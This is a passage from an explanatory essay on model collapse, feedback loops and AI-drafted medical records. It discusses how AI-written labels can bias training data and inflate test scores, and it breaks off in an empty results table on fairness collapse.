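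The differences have caused disputes. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict the π²/6 result. It reports that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. Part of the disagreement comes from the set-up, because the paper studies one round of training rather than a chain of models, as Barzilai and Shamir (2025) point out in *When Models Don't Collapse*. In that round, some labels come from a source that differs from the truth, and adding more labels from that source cannot correct the difference.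 This set-up may be more relevant to a hospital whose scribe always omits the same details.

Schaeffer and colleagues, the strongest critics of the claim that models will collapse, weighted the published results by how closely each study matched real practice. They concluded that average error will not grow catastrophically or without limit, but that models will lose some rare cases, though they could not say how many or how quickly. For a radiologist looking for an unusual fracture, that loss matters more than average error. They also took real practice to mean a large company training on the web. Their forecast is optimistic because such a company has plenty of varied data, which a small clinic with a few thousand notes does not.

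### What accumulation needs in order to work

Barzilai and Shamir studied *maximum likelihood*, a method that chooses the model under which the observed data would have been most probable. Ordinary language-model training approximates it. In their set-up, each generation adds as many synthetic records as there were human records at the start, and nobody adds new human records. They proved that the models can stay close to the truth even as the human share of the file approaches zero, provided that the number of records per generation grows slightly as the number of generations increases.

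The proof requires that a small change in the model's parameters change its output only slightly. It also requires that the data contain enough information to determine every parameter, and that the same records be possible under every model. Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately.

Without the conditions, accumulation can fail immediately. Barzilai and Shamir constructed a case in which the first model is almost perfect but gives a tiny probability to values that never occur in reality. The set of records it generates has a fixed chance of including one of these values, however large the set is. If it does, the second model gives that value a high probability, even though its training data still include all the real records. Barzilai and Shamir call the example artificial and doubt that collapse this fast could happen in a model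 that responds smoothly to its data.

A hospital's archive also keeps receiving human notes. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, published in November 2026, analysed this situation for a bell curve, with human and synthetic records mixed together and no marks to tell them apart. They found the exact condition under which the estimates eventually reach the truth:

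1. For each round, take the fraction of the new records that is real.
2. Multiply it by the new records' share of the whole file.
3. Add the results over all rounds. The estimates reach the truth if this sum grows without limit, and otherwise they don't.

With batches of equal size, new records make up roughly 1/*t* of the file in round *t*. If real records are a constant 1% of each batch, multiplying the two shares and adding over all rounds gives 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). This sum grows without limit, so even with 1% the error eventually approaches zero. The real share can also fall to zero if it falls slowly enough, for example in proportion to 1/log *t*. If it falls in proportion to 1/√*t*, the sum is finite and some error remains forever. With no new real records, the average squared error of the estimated mean stays within twice its starting value.

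The error can take a very long time to fall when most new records are synthetic. While synthetic records make up less than half of each new batch, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. At 75% synthetic it takes four times as much, at 90% 32 times, and at 99% about 10¹⁵ times. A hospital with five years of notes and a steady flow of new ones would need 160 years of notes to halve the squared error at 90%. In simulations that began with only 20 real values, the error at 90% rose by a quarter before it began to fall.

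Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated photographs. Every mixture with some new real photographs produced a better model than the first, but when the generated share was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory hadn't predicted. They suggest that the improvement might have continued with a larger model or better training.

In the theory, a synthetic record contains only information the previous model already had, whereas a scribe's note about a new patient includes new facts from the conversation. These percentages therefore don't correspond to the share of notes that a scribe drafts, and a file in which AI drafted 90% of the notes may be much better than the calculation suggests. The calculation fits better for whatever the drafts consistently omit, because they add no new information about it.

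### How accurate human records are

These proofs assume that the human records are perfect samples of the truth, but no hospital has such records. *Systematic Review of Discharge Coding Accuracy* (Burns, Rigby and colleagues, 2012) covers British studies that compared hospitals' codes with patients' case notes. The median accuracy for diagnosis codes was 80.3%. For the main diagnosis, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 96.0% after 2002, when a new payment system made hospitals' income depend on their codes. A realistic baseline is therefore about 4 to 20 wrong diagnosis codes per 100, depending on the period and the kind of diagnosis.

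These figures measure only how accurately coders translated notes into codes. If a doctor forgot to write down a long flight, a coder who correctly coded the incomplete note would count as accurate, so the labels were probably somewhat less accurate than the figures suggest.

Human notes also repeat one another. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined more than 104 million notes from one American health system and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for those written in 2020. Much of this copying is harmless, since a list of allergies should stay the same from visit to visit. But copying also lets old mistakes spread, and it means that an archive of a million human notes contains far less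 independent writing than a million separately written notes would.

A coding tool that was wrong 5% of the time would be more accurate than many human coders in the British studies. It could still do more harm if its errors were systematic.

### Old records go out of date

An archive is useful only while its patients resemble today's. No note from before late 2019 mentions COVID-19. In October 2015 American hospitals moved from about 14,000 diagnosis codes to nearly 70,000, so older codes often have no exact modern equivalent. Treatments change too, and a model trained on old notes may recommend drugs that doctors no longer use.

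Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much worse models predicted patient deaths after a Boston hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. They scored each model by the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the change, this score fell by 0.29 for one common type of model, which can be enough to make a good model almost useless.

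When the researchers in the same study grouped the raw fields into clinical concepts, so that two differently named blood-pressure fields counted as one, the fall was only 0.06. Much of the apparent staleness therefore came from the format of the records rather than from medicine. But grouping can't supply cases of a new disease, for which a hospital needs new human records. The result by Turgeman and Tirer suggests that a steady supply of new records would help more than a large but ageing archive. Their proof assumes that the truth stays the same, so it doesn't show how large that supply must be when practice is changing.

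### Choosing what to keep

Most developers train on a selection from an archive, and selection can undo the benefit of accumulation. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* considers a hospital that can't see other hospitals' data and judges generated records by how closely they resemble its own. Every record that passes this filter looks realistic, but the filter keeps removing cases that are unusual for that hospital, even if they are common elsewhere.

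The paper proves that under these conditions variety shrinks towards zero even though nobody deletes anything. Suppose that filtering halves the variance of each new batch. Adding the first batch to an equally large set of human originals reduces the file's variance to 75% of its original level. The figure falls to about 49% by the fourth generation and about 11% by the hundredth, when the human originals are only a tiny part of the file.

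The accompanying experiments with image generators had mixed results. After ten rounds on a collection of small photographs, three standard filters all produced less variety than choosing images at random, and two also produced worse images. On a collection of faces, the same filters beat random choice on both variety and quality. Letting several institutions build a shared basis for comparison, without exchanging images, worked better than the standard filters on the small photographs. The researchers left the original photographs out of the growing collection, so these experiments don't test how well human originals protect against a bad filter.

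A filter can also favour variety. Shi and colleagues chose subsets of generated images that differed widely from one another, and their generators kept producing new pictures for longer. The argument that developers filter their data therefore depends on how they filter, since removing gibberish is safe enough but selecting the most typical notes is dangerous.

Selection also affects which facts a model can use. When there are thousands of possible measurements, developers often rank them by how strongly each is related to the label and keep only the highest-ranked. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, tested this step on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. As models relabelled the data over successive generations, the ranking drifted and the procedure selected different genes. Even models that then learned from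 the real labels predicted worse, because they were using the wrong genes.

If scribes tended to omit travel, a team might find little connection between flights and the recorded trigger for a clot, and drop travel history from its table. Better labels later wouldn't restore it. Zhang and Chen show that keeping old labels alongside new ones can prevent this loss, but only if the combined labels still rank the relevant measurements above the irrelevant ones. If the ranking has already reversed, more data will confirm the wrong choice.

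### When a limited error is still too large

The π²/6 bound limits the final error to a multiple of the first model's error, so the final error can still be large when the first model is poor. Suppose a small specialty clinic has the same 20 measurements but only 30 patients. Then *V* = 100 × 20/9, or about 222, and the first model's typical error is 15 points. Accumulation keeps the error below about 19 points, which may be too much for any clinical use on a scale of 0 to 100. Most of that error comes from having too few patients, and AI-written labels make it somewhat worse.

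Average error can also stay stable while rare cases are lost. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the theory connecting accumulation to stable performance is about average error, and that nobody has worked out the corresponding results for other kinds of collapse. In the X-ray experiment by He and colleagues, a 25% share of human reports kept perplexity low but did not restore the vocabulary, which gives some reason for concern.

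Defenders of accumulation can reply that the archive still contains the old examples of rare findings, and that developers can give them extra weight in training. This is an advantage over replacement, which discards those examples, but it works only for findings that someone has thought to look for.

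## The view that test labels suffer most

Old human-written records protect a model's training set much more than its test set. Developers want to know how a model will do on today's cases, so they tend to test it on recent ones, as Nestor and colleagues did. A hospital that bought an ambient scribe in 2024 could easily end up with a training set written mostly by people and a test set drafted mostly by AI.

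Test scores also guide most other decisions about a model, such as which of two candidates to buy and whether to retrain. If AI-written records damage a model, a lower score on sound test labels leads somebody to investigate, but the score stays high if the test labels contain the same mistakes. This is true however large the archive is and however carefully the developers filtered the training data.

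Such a test can also penalise a better model. Suppose the test set includes the case of the woman whose scribe left out her long flight, labelled "unprovoked". A model that uses only the notes predicts "unprovoked" and is marked correct. A model that also uses the recording detects the flight and correctly predicts "provoked", but is marked wrong.

### Incorporation bias

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call part of this problem *incorporation bias*, which arises when the result of the test under study helps determine what counts as the correct answer. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this bias makes a test look more accurate than it is, and it often occurs when the correct answer depends on a clinician's judgement. For example, one study tested whether X-rays and CT scans could detect a faulty shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. It treated doctors'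 decision to operate on the shunt as the correct answer, but the scans could have influenced that decision.

Police research has had the same problem. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines three studies of how well officers recognise people impaired by drugs. The officers relied on a field sobriety test to decide who was impaired, and all three studies then used the same test as the correct answer.

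With AI-written records, incorporation bias is clearest when a vendor scores its drafting model against signed notes that began as the model's own drafts. But a model and a label can also share errors when neither influenced the other. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, experts made the labels from the same image the model read. The review found no study in which the model's answer had contributed to the expert's label, so strictly speaking there was no incorporation bias. Yet neither the expert nor the model can see a lesion that doesn't show up on the image. In one set of human cadaver jaws, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed.

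In one study, a product from a commercial family of dental AI tools found 92.3% of the lesions that two people had marked on the same X-rays. In another study, where two specialists had marked lesions on three-dimensional scans instead, a product from the same family found 47.9%. The first study covered only 60 teeth and the patients were different, so the choice of labels may explain only part of the gap.

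Hiding the model's answers from the people who label the test prevents incorporation bias, but it doesn't help when their evidence is incomplete. An expert who labels the woman's clot from her signed note will call it unprovoked, even without seeing the model's answer, because the note omits her flight. To learn of the flight, the expert would have to listen to the recording or ask the patient.

### How shared errors change a score

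When there are only two categories, such as "provoked" and "unprovoked", a model's answer is marked correct if the model and the label are both right or both wrong, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

Adding the model's error rate to the label's error rate counts the shared errors twice. The share of cases in which at least one of them is wrong is therefore model error + label error − shared error, and both are right in all the other cases. Adding back the cases in which both are wrong gives:

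measured agreement = 1 − model error − label error + 2 × shared error

Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong. Model A is wrong in 15% of cases and Model B in only 5%. For 1,000 cases, the counts are:

| | Model A, independent errors | Model A, all label errors shared | Model B, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 850 | 855 |
| Only the model wrong | 135 | 50 | 45 |
| Only the label wrong | 85 | 0 | 95 |
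| Both wrong | 15 | 100 | 5 |
| Measured accuracy | 78% | 95% | 86% |
| True accuracy | 85% | 85% | 95% |

If 10% of the test labels are wrong and Model A shares all of those errors, it scores 95% and beats Model B, whose true accuracy is 10 points higher. Even a perfect model would score only 90%.

The middle column shows what happens if Model A wrote the drafts and reviewers corrected a third of its 150 errors without adding any of their own. The remaining 100 become label errors, all shared with Model A, and it scores 95% because the reviewers changed only 50 labels. More careless reviewers would raise its score, up to 100% if they corrected nothing.

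The formula also shows that measured agreement exceeds true accuracy when twice the shared error is greater than the label error, or equivalently, when the model shares more than half of the label errors. Model A would score its true 85% if it shared exactly half of them, and would match Model B's score if it shared 55%.

When label errors are independent of the models' errors, the models share far fewer than half of them. Such errors lower both models' scores but leave the models in the right order. Even if 20% of the labels were wrong at random, Model A would score 71% and Model B 77%. A fairly inaccurate set of human labels can therefore rank models better than a more accurate set of AI-written ones. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar result from simulations of medical tests. The measured difference between two tests was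 badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not.

Independent errors can still badly distort scores for uncommon conditions. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example of 1,000 cases, 100 of them truly positive, in which 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives are mislabelled. A model that finds 80% of the true cases appears to find only 50%, because half of the 180 cases labelled positive are really negative.

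Correlated errors can have the opposite effect, as a worked example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows. To apply its numbers to clots, suppose 100 patients had provoked clots, the notes mention the trigger for only 50 of them, and a model finds 80 of the 100. If the model does equally well with and without a mention, it finds 40 of the 50 recorded cases and correctly scores 80% against the notes. If it does better when the note mentions the trigger (a correlation of 0.4), it finds 48 of the 50 recorded cases and 32 of the others, so it scores 96% even though it still finds only 80 of the 100 patients.

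When there are many possible codes, a model and a label can both be wrong and still disagree. Inflation then requires both to tend toward the same wrong code, which is plausible if one drafting tool influenced both. Statistical correction is difficult without better labels. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several correction methods and found that all performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were correlated.

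### An experiment with human reviewers

The clearest experiment on AI-assisted test labels comes from outside medicine. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from New York discussions about COVID-19 and vaccination, and 20 possible labels, such as "getting back to normal" and "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

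Each worker did one version of the task:

- In the control version, workers saw no suggestions.
- In the second version, they saw a list of suggested tags below the excerpt, which came from GPT-4.
- In the third version, they saw the same list with a statement that it came from AI.
- In the last version, the form already had GPT-4's suggestions highlighted.

The researchers repeated the second version with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They also ran the control and the GPT-4 list on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

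They scored the models by *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key, and *recall* is the share of the answer key's labels that the model found. F1 is low if either is low, and a perfect match scores 1. Suppose the answer key gives a label to 10 excerpts and the model gives it to 20, with 6 in common. Precision is 30%, recall is 60%, and F1 is 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.40.

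GPT-4 had an average F1 of .47 on the New York excerpts when scored against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and .79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Its answers were the same both times. Llama's score rose from .44 to .79 in the same way. The increase varied by label. GPT-4's score rose from .28 to .82 on "trust, rapport and relationships" but stayed at .81 on "discussion of post-pandemic future".

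When the workers couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, their majority labels included 40% of them. With the suggestions on screen, the majority labels included 81% to 87%, even when the form said the suggestions came from AI. Inattention probably doesn't explain the increase. Workers got about 12% of simple check questions wrong, with no significant difference between versions, and those who saw suggestions took longer per excerpt, partly because they also had to rate them.

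A researcher using the assisted labels would also have drawn different conclusions about New Yorkers. The unassisted workers labeled 4 excerpts with the motive "basing decisions on data", while those who saw GPT-4's list labeled 19 with it.

Agreement among the workers also rose. The share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five people chose was 8% without help and 38% when the form highlighted them. Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that labels are reliable if every reviewer saw the same draft, though institutions often treat it as a sign of reliability.

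One objection is that the unassisted labels were poor. The workers weren't experts, the categories were open to interpretation, and agreement between people in a preliminary test was only low or medium. Noisy labels lower a model's score, so .47 may well be too low for GPT-4. Some of the rise to .79 could come from better labels, for example if the suggestions reminded people of labels they had overlooked.

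This reply has some force, but the experiment can't show how much of the rise it explains, because nobody established the right answers, and some excerpts may not have one. Scoring Llama against the labels people made with GPT-4's suggestions, and GPT-4 against those made with Llama's, would help. Both models should do better on either set if the suggestions only improved the labels, whereas each should do best on the set it influenced if people copied the suggestions.

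The inflation is probably smaller for more factual labels. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) summarises earlier research in which language models matched or beat online workers on fairly objective tasks but struggled with subjective ones. "Clot visible on CT" is fairly objective, but "provoked", "made a threatening gesture" and "expressed suicidal thoughts" require judgement, and institutions care a great deal about labels like these. Clinicians may also resist bad suggestions better than online workers do, although how much they change in a draft is a separate question.

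### The dispute over AI judges in search

Researchers who test search engines rely on *relevance judgments*, labels that record how well a document answers a query. Many of these labels come from TREC, an annual evaluation supported by the US standards agency NIST. Human assessors judge a sample of the documents that competing systems retrieve, and the organisers use those judgments to rank the systems. Language models can now make these judgments much more cheaply.

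The case for using AI labels in tests depends mostly on *Kendall's tau*, which measures how similarly two sets of labels rank the same systems. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, and it falls by 0.02 for every 1% of pairs ranked in opposite orders. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites values of 0.8 and higher for AI and human labels. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared human labels for 22 queries with labels from a group of language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two sets of labels ranked whole systems similarly but differed more on individual queries. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that AI labels can reliably replace human labels for ranking whole systems.

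*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) had already rejected a similar conclusion from the previous year's TREC data. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) objects that no system can score better than the model that wrote the labels, so the test can't show that a system is better than that model. In the example above, a perfect model scored 90% for the same reason.

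Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, simulated what happens when systems use the AI judge that evaluates them. They took the 60 best entries from TREC 2024 and the labels from an AI judge called Umbrela. On the original entries, Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs (a tau of 0.84). The researchers then re-sorted each entry's results by Umbrela's labels and scored the new versions.

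Re-sorting improved the results according to the human assessors, so developers have a good reason to do it. But disagreement between Umbrela and the humans rose to 18% of pairs. Tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems, where researchers most need to know which system is better. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human labels.

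This is close to a worst case, because the systems sorted their results by the same labels that were later used to score them. It is consistent with the favourable results from TREC, where few of the original entries used an AI judge. (Nick Craswell of Microsoft is an author of both papers.) AI labels seem to work reasonably well when used to rank systems developed separately from the judge. A hospital doesn't meet that condition if it trains a model on its scribe's notes and tests it on more notes from the same scribe.

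*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) argues for the more modest aim of using AI to help human assessors use their time better, instead of replacing them. This sounds sensible, but the workers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues also had AI help, so much depends on whether the assessors see the AI's answer before giving their own.

### Judges that favour related models

An AI judge's scores can be biased even when it is testing a different model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that AI judges favoured "student" models trained on text that the judge or a related model had written. The bias was stronger for smaller students and especially hard to detect on subjective questions. Dietz and colleagues also cite studies in which AI judges preferred text from their own model family even when people saw no meaningful difference in quality.

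Dietz and colleagues report that the AI judge at Valence, a company that sells AI coaching for workplaces, rated coaching sessions more highly than people did. The company now uses different models for coaching and scoring, and it calibrates the scores against human labels.

If a successor model learned from an AI scribe's notes and a related model drafted or judged the test labels, the successor could score higher simply for writing like the scribe. The effect on institutional records is unknown because these studies mostly concern chatbots and search.

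Using a second vendor's model as the judge may help less than hoped. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of .62) more than either agreed with the unassisted workers. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) cites a 2025 study of search that likewise found more agreement among AI assessors than between AI and people. Two models may agree because both are right, or because they learned the same mistakes from overlapping training data.

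Human evaluation seems to be getting less common in published research. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, used language models to sort more than 9,000 papers from language-technology conferences. By their count, 61% of the papers on generating longer texts included some human evaluation in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Only about half of the papers with human evaluation that they examined included the guidelines given to evaluators.

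### Benchmarks made from institutional records

Some medical test labels began as AI drafts. ACI-Bench, a public benchmark for tools that write notes from consultations, has 207 invented or role-played visits that were originally marketing demonstrations. An automatic system generated the reference notes, which medical experts then checked and rewrote (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023, *Aci-bench*). Annotators later corrected errors and marked statements that the conversation didn't support, and the researchers removed most of those statements. Because the visits were not real, ACI-Bench doesn't show what happens when a hospital turns its own files into a test. Its notes also got far more checking than routine notes do, but reviewers looked mainly for mistakes and unsupported statements, and they can more easily overlook something the draft left out.

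A newer benchmark uses real records. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 45 recorded rehabilitation sessions and compared the models' notes with those therapists had written in their routine work. The researchers call the therapists' notes a gold standard, but they don't report checking whether AI had helped draft any of them. One passage describes the researchers' instructions to the models as "the prompt they were written under", where "they" seems to mean the therapists' notes. This could suggest that AI helped write those notes, or it may mean only that they followed the same format.

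The contents of the notes suggest that therapists wrote most of them. When the researchers split the notes into 862 claims, a panel of language models found no support in the recordings for 475. The notes included things therapists had seen or measured but nobody had said aloud, such as how a patient walked. A tool that works only from audio could not have supplied these. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't rule out that a therapist expanded an AI draft.

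Nobody appears to have published an audit of an institutional benchmark whose reference labels were produced after AI drafting began. Ordinary research papers are unlikely to fill the gap. Alkhattab and Bokhary found that the main reporting guidelines for medical AI cover how researchers produced their labels and who did the work, but not whether the labels were independent of the system being tested.

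### An audit that would settle the matter

A hospital could find out how far its own tests mislead if it had kept the recordings, the AI drafts and the signed notes. The audit would have four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of test cases, including those where the model and the label agree. Shared errors are all among the agreements, so a team that rechecks only disagreements will never find one.
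2. Have at least two clinicians label each case from the recording, scans and laboratory results, without seeing the draft, the signed note or any model's answer.
3. Score several models against both the old and the new labels. Include one model that learned from the scribe's notes and one with no connection to the scribe.
4. Count the shared errors for each model, separately for notes that AI drafted and notes that people wrote from scratch.

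The comparison in the last step matters because a model trained on human notes can pick up human habits too. If doctors rarely recorded patients' travel before the hospital adopted the scribe, its older tests had a similar flaw.

With 1,000 cases and a label error rate of 10%, the audit would find about 100 wrong labels. That is enough to estimate the shared fraction to within about 10 percentage points, so the audit could distinguish 70% from the critical 50%, but not 55% from 50%. Rare findings would need a larger or more targeted sample. The new labels could also help correct the old ones.

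If the model trained on the scribe's notes shared most of the label errors and lost its lead under the new labels, the hospital would have been using a faulty test to choose models. If it shared well under half of the errors and the models kept their order, the old test would be good enough for choosing between them, though their scores would probably be a little too low.

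## How much labelling bias passes to the next model

A successor model can copy, weaken or amplify the bias in its labels. Suppose 40% of lung clots have a trigger, but scribes omit so many triggers that only 30% of the labels are "provoked". A successor that calls 30% of new clots provoked has copied the bias, and one that calls 25% provoked has amplified it. If the hospital files the amplifying model's answers as labels, the next model learns from labels that are even further from the truth.

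### A ceiling on amplification

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) calculated how much such a loop can amplify bias. They were thinking of internet photo tags, but the calculation applies to any set of labels.

The loop starts with only human labels. In each later round, people label *m* new cases, the latest model labels another *k*, and the developers train a new model from scratch on all the data accumulated so far.

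Bias here means the gap between the model's answers and the human labels on one chosen number, such as the share of clots called provoked. One round of training can add at most δ to this gap. If δ is 2 points and 30% of the training labels are "provoked", the model will on average call between 28% and 32% of clots provoked. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the total gap never exceeds δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*, however many rounds follow.

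The formula describes the point at which new batches stop making the file more biased. Suppose the labels in the file have drifted *x* points from the human ones. A model trained on them drifts by at most *x* + δ. The next batch mixes the model's labels, which have that drift, with human labels, which have none, so its average drift is (*x* + δ) × *k*/(*m* + *k*). The file stops getting worse when this average equals the file's own drift, which happens at *x* = δ*k*/*m*. Adding the model's own δ gives the model's maximum drift at that point, δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

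If δ is 2 points, the ceiling is 4 points when people supply half of the new labels and 10 points when they supply 20%. When they supply 1%, it is 200 points, which is effectively no limit. With no new human labels there is no ceiling, as in the earlier regression example, where the bias never stopped growing.

A large archive slows the growth of bias but doesn't lower the maximum it can reach. The table shows the model's bias in points if every round adds the full 2 points and each batch is small compared with the archive.

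| Size of the file | 20% of new labels human | 50% of new labels human |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 times | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 100 times | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Limit | 10 | 4 |

If the developers kept only the newest batch each time and used 20% human labels, the bias would reach 9 points after ten rounds. An institution that keeps its archive has much more time to notice the problem.

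The proof rests on several assumptions, and institutional records break most of them:

- The mix of cases never changes. In a hospital it does, as new diseases appear and practice shifts.
- Human labels are free of the model's influence. He and colleagues point out that AI-written text persists in the health record from one visit to the next, so a doctor who writes a note unaided may still copy from an old AI draft. If people supplied 20% of the labels but copied half of those from AI drafts, the ceiling would double from 10 points to 20.
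- People and the model label random samples of the same cases. In the health system described in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), outpatient clinicians chose whether to use a scribe. If every emergency doctor uses one and no surgeon does, a hospital may have 20% human labels overall but none for emergency patients, and no ceiling applies to them.
- The newest model writes the new labels. A hospital's scribe may come from a vendor and never learn from the hospital's notes, which breaks the loop in the hospital's favour. If the scribe's labels are 10 points too low and it writes 80% of them, the new labels are 8 points too low on average, and they stay there.
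- Training doesn't add more bias as the file grows. This is probably safe for most models.

The calculation also leaves out human review, which should reduce the bias.

### Why the likeliest label adds bias

The ceiling is useful only if δ is small, and δ depends heavily on how a model turns its probabilities into labels. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, photos of female health workers don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor, and two-thirds of the women in the training data are nurses. A model that always picks the most likely label calls every woman a nurse, which adds 33 percentage points of bias in a single round. A model that samples labels in proportion to its probabilities calls a random two-thirds of the women nurses and the rest doctors, which preserves the balance.

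Sampling makes individual answers worse. Always choosing "nurse" is right for 67% of the photos, whereas sampling is right for 56% (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓). Developers who want accuracy therefore prefer the most likely label. Nobody wants a randomly chosen diagnosis in a patient's hospital file. A coding tool could instead store its probabilities beside the code it suggests, so that a later training set could count a doubtful clot as 70% unprovoked and 30% provoked.

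Some models that pick the most likely label still behave as if they were sampling labels. Researchers have found that image classifiers that have fitted every label in their training set, including the unpredictable ones, tend to reproduce the mix of labels on similar training photos. It is unclear whether language models do this too.

### From dogs to quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three kinds of data. The first was CIFAR-5m, a large set of computer-generated pictures of animals and vehicles, which they rearranged so that half the pictures showed dogs. They started with 50,000 labelled pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures the model called dogs rose by 0.8 points when the model labelled 80% of each batch, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set had grown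 tenfold, so a team that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the bias.

The bias was much larger in imSitu, a collection of photos with labels for an activity and the people doing it. In activities where women made up 60% to 80% of the labelled people, such as cooking, the overall share of women was about 70%, but the first model called 90% of the people women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of each batch and 95% when it labelled half. In activities with mostly men, the predictions became more male. Since δ was about 20 points, the calculated ceilings were 170% and 110%, both above 100% and therefore no limit on the possible results.

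Most of the bias added on imSitu appeared before any feedback. The first model, trained only on human labels, had already added 20 of the eventual 27 points. An institution that checked for bias only after several generations would miss the largest increase.

In the last experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences from the web and wrote 80% of each new batch. The researchers compared top-p sampling with *beam search*, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step and outputs the best complete one. Using beam search for text is roughly like choosing the most likely label. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per text, which the researchers used as a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. The increase with beam search exceeded the estimated ceiling, probably because δ was not guaranteed to be small in later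 rounds.

Amplification can also make text less toxic. About 23% of the human texts were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. The figure stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. A police report or case note that leaves out threats and insults is less accurate, though a chatbot company might welcome the reduction. A vendor that sets its drafting tool to produce the most predictable text may therefore add bias unintentionally.

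### Variables lost before training

Biased labels can harm a model before its final training begins by causing the screening step to drop relevant variables, as the drifting gene rankings showed earlier. Zhang and Chen call this *screening collapse*. Screening keeps a relevant variable if it scores higher than the irrelevant variables competing for the last places. Labels from earlier models can shrink or reverse that margin, and noise in a limited sample can easily erase a small margin.

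Their theory covers a case where each model learns only from patients labelled by the previous model, and there are more variables than patients. With so few patients, a model can't determine the weight of every variable, so some of the original signal is lost each round. If the variables are independent, the share that survives each round is, on average, the number of patients divided by the number of variables. With 1,000 patients and 4,000 variables, a quarter of the signal survives one round and less than 2% survives three.

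With no noise in the generated labels, the choice of variables eventually becomes random. If the pipeline keeps 100 of the 4,000 variables, each relevant variable then has a 2.5% chance of being kept. Losing a relevant variable matters less where the remaining variables contain the same information.

In the gene-activity experiment, Zhang and Chen found the drift with all three ranking methods they tried, over 100 random splits into training and test data. Using real labels for half the observations generally reduced the drift. Accumulating old and new labels gave the lowest prediction error when the final model also learned from the current labels, but one ranking method still selected an unstable set of genes.

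This danger applies mainly to models built from large tables, such as scores that predict a patient's risk from thousands of measurements. A language model that reads whole notes usually has no such separate step, though it can still learn to give a detail too little weight.

### Fairness collapse

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested whether repeated training widens the differences in how a language model treats men and women. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided evenly among 28 professions. The model then wrote the next training set, and they repeated this for five rounds.

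The model produced the text in two ways. In the first, it continued each biography from the opening 30 tokens (words or parts of words), writing roughly half the text. In the second, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples. The study also compared updating the same model in every round with restarting from the original one.

To measure bias, the researchers gave each model real biographies and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. They compared how often it chose correctly for men and for women in the same profession, and combined the differences into one score. A higher score means a wider gap between men and women.

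| Round | Same model updated, continued biographies | Same model updated, whole biographies | Model restarted, continued biographies | Model restarted, whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
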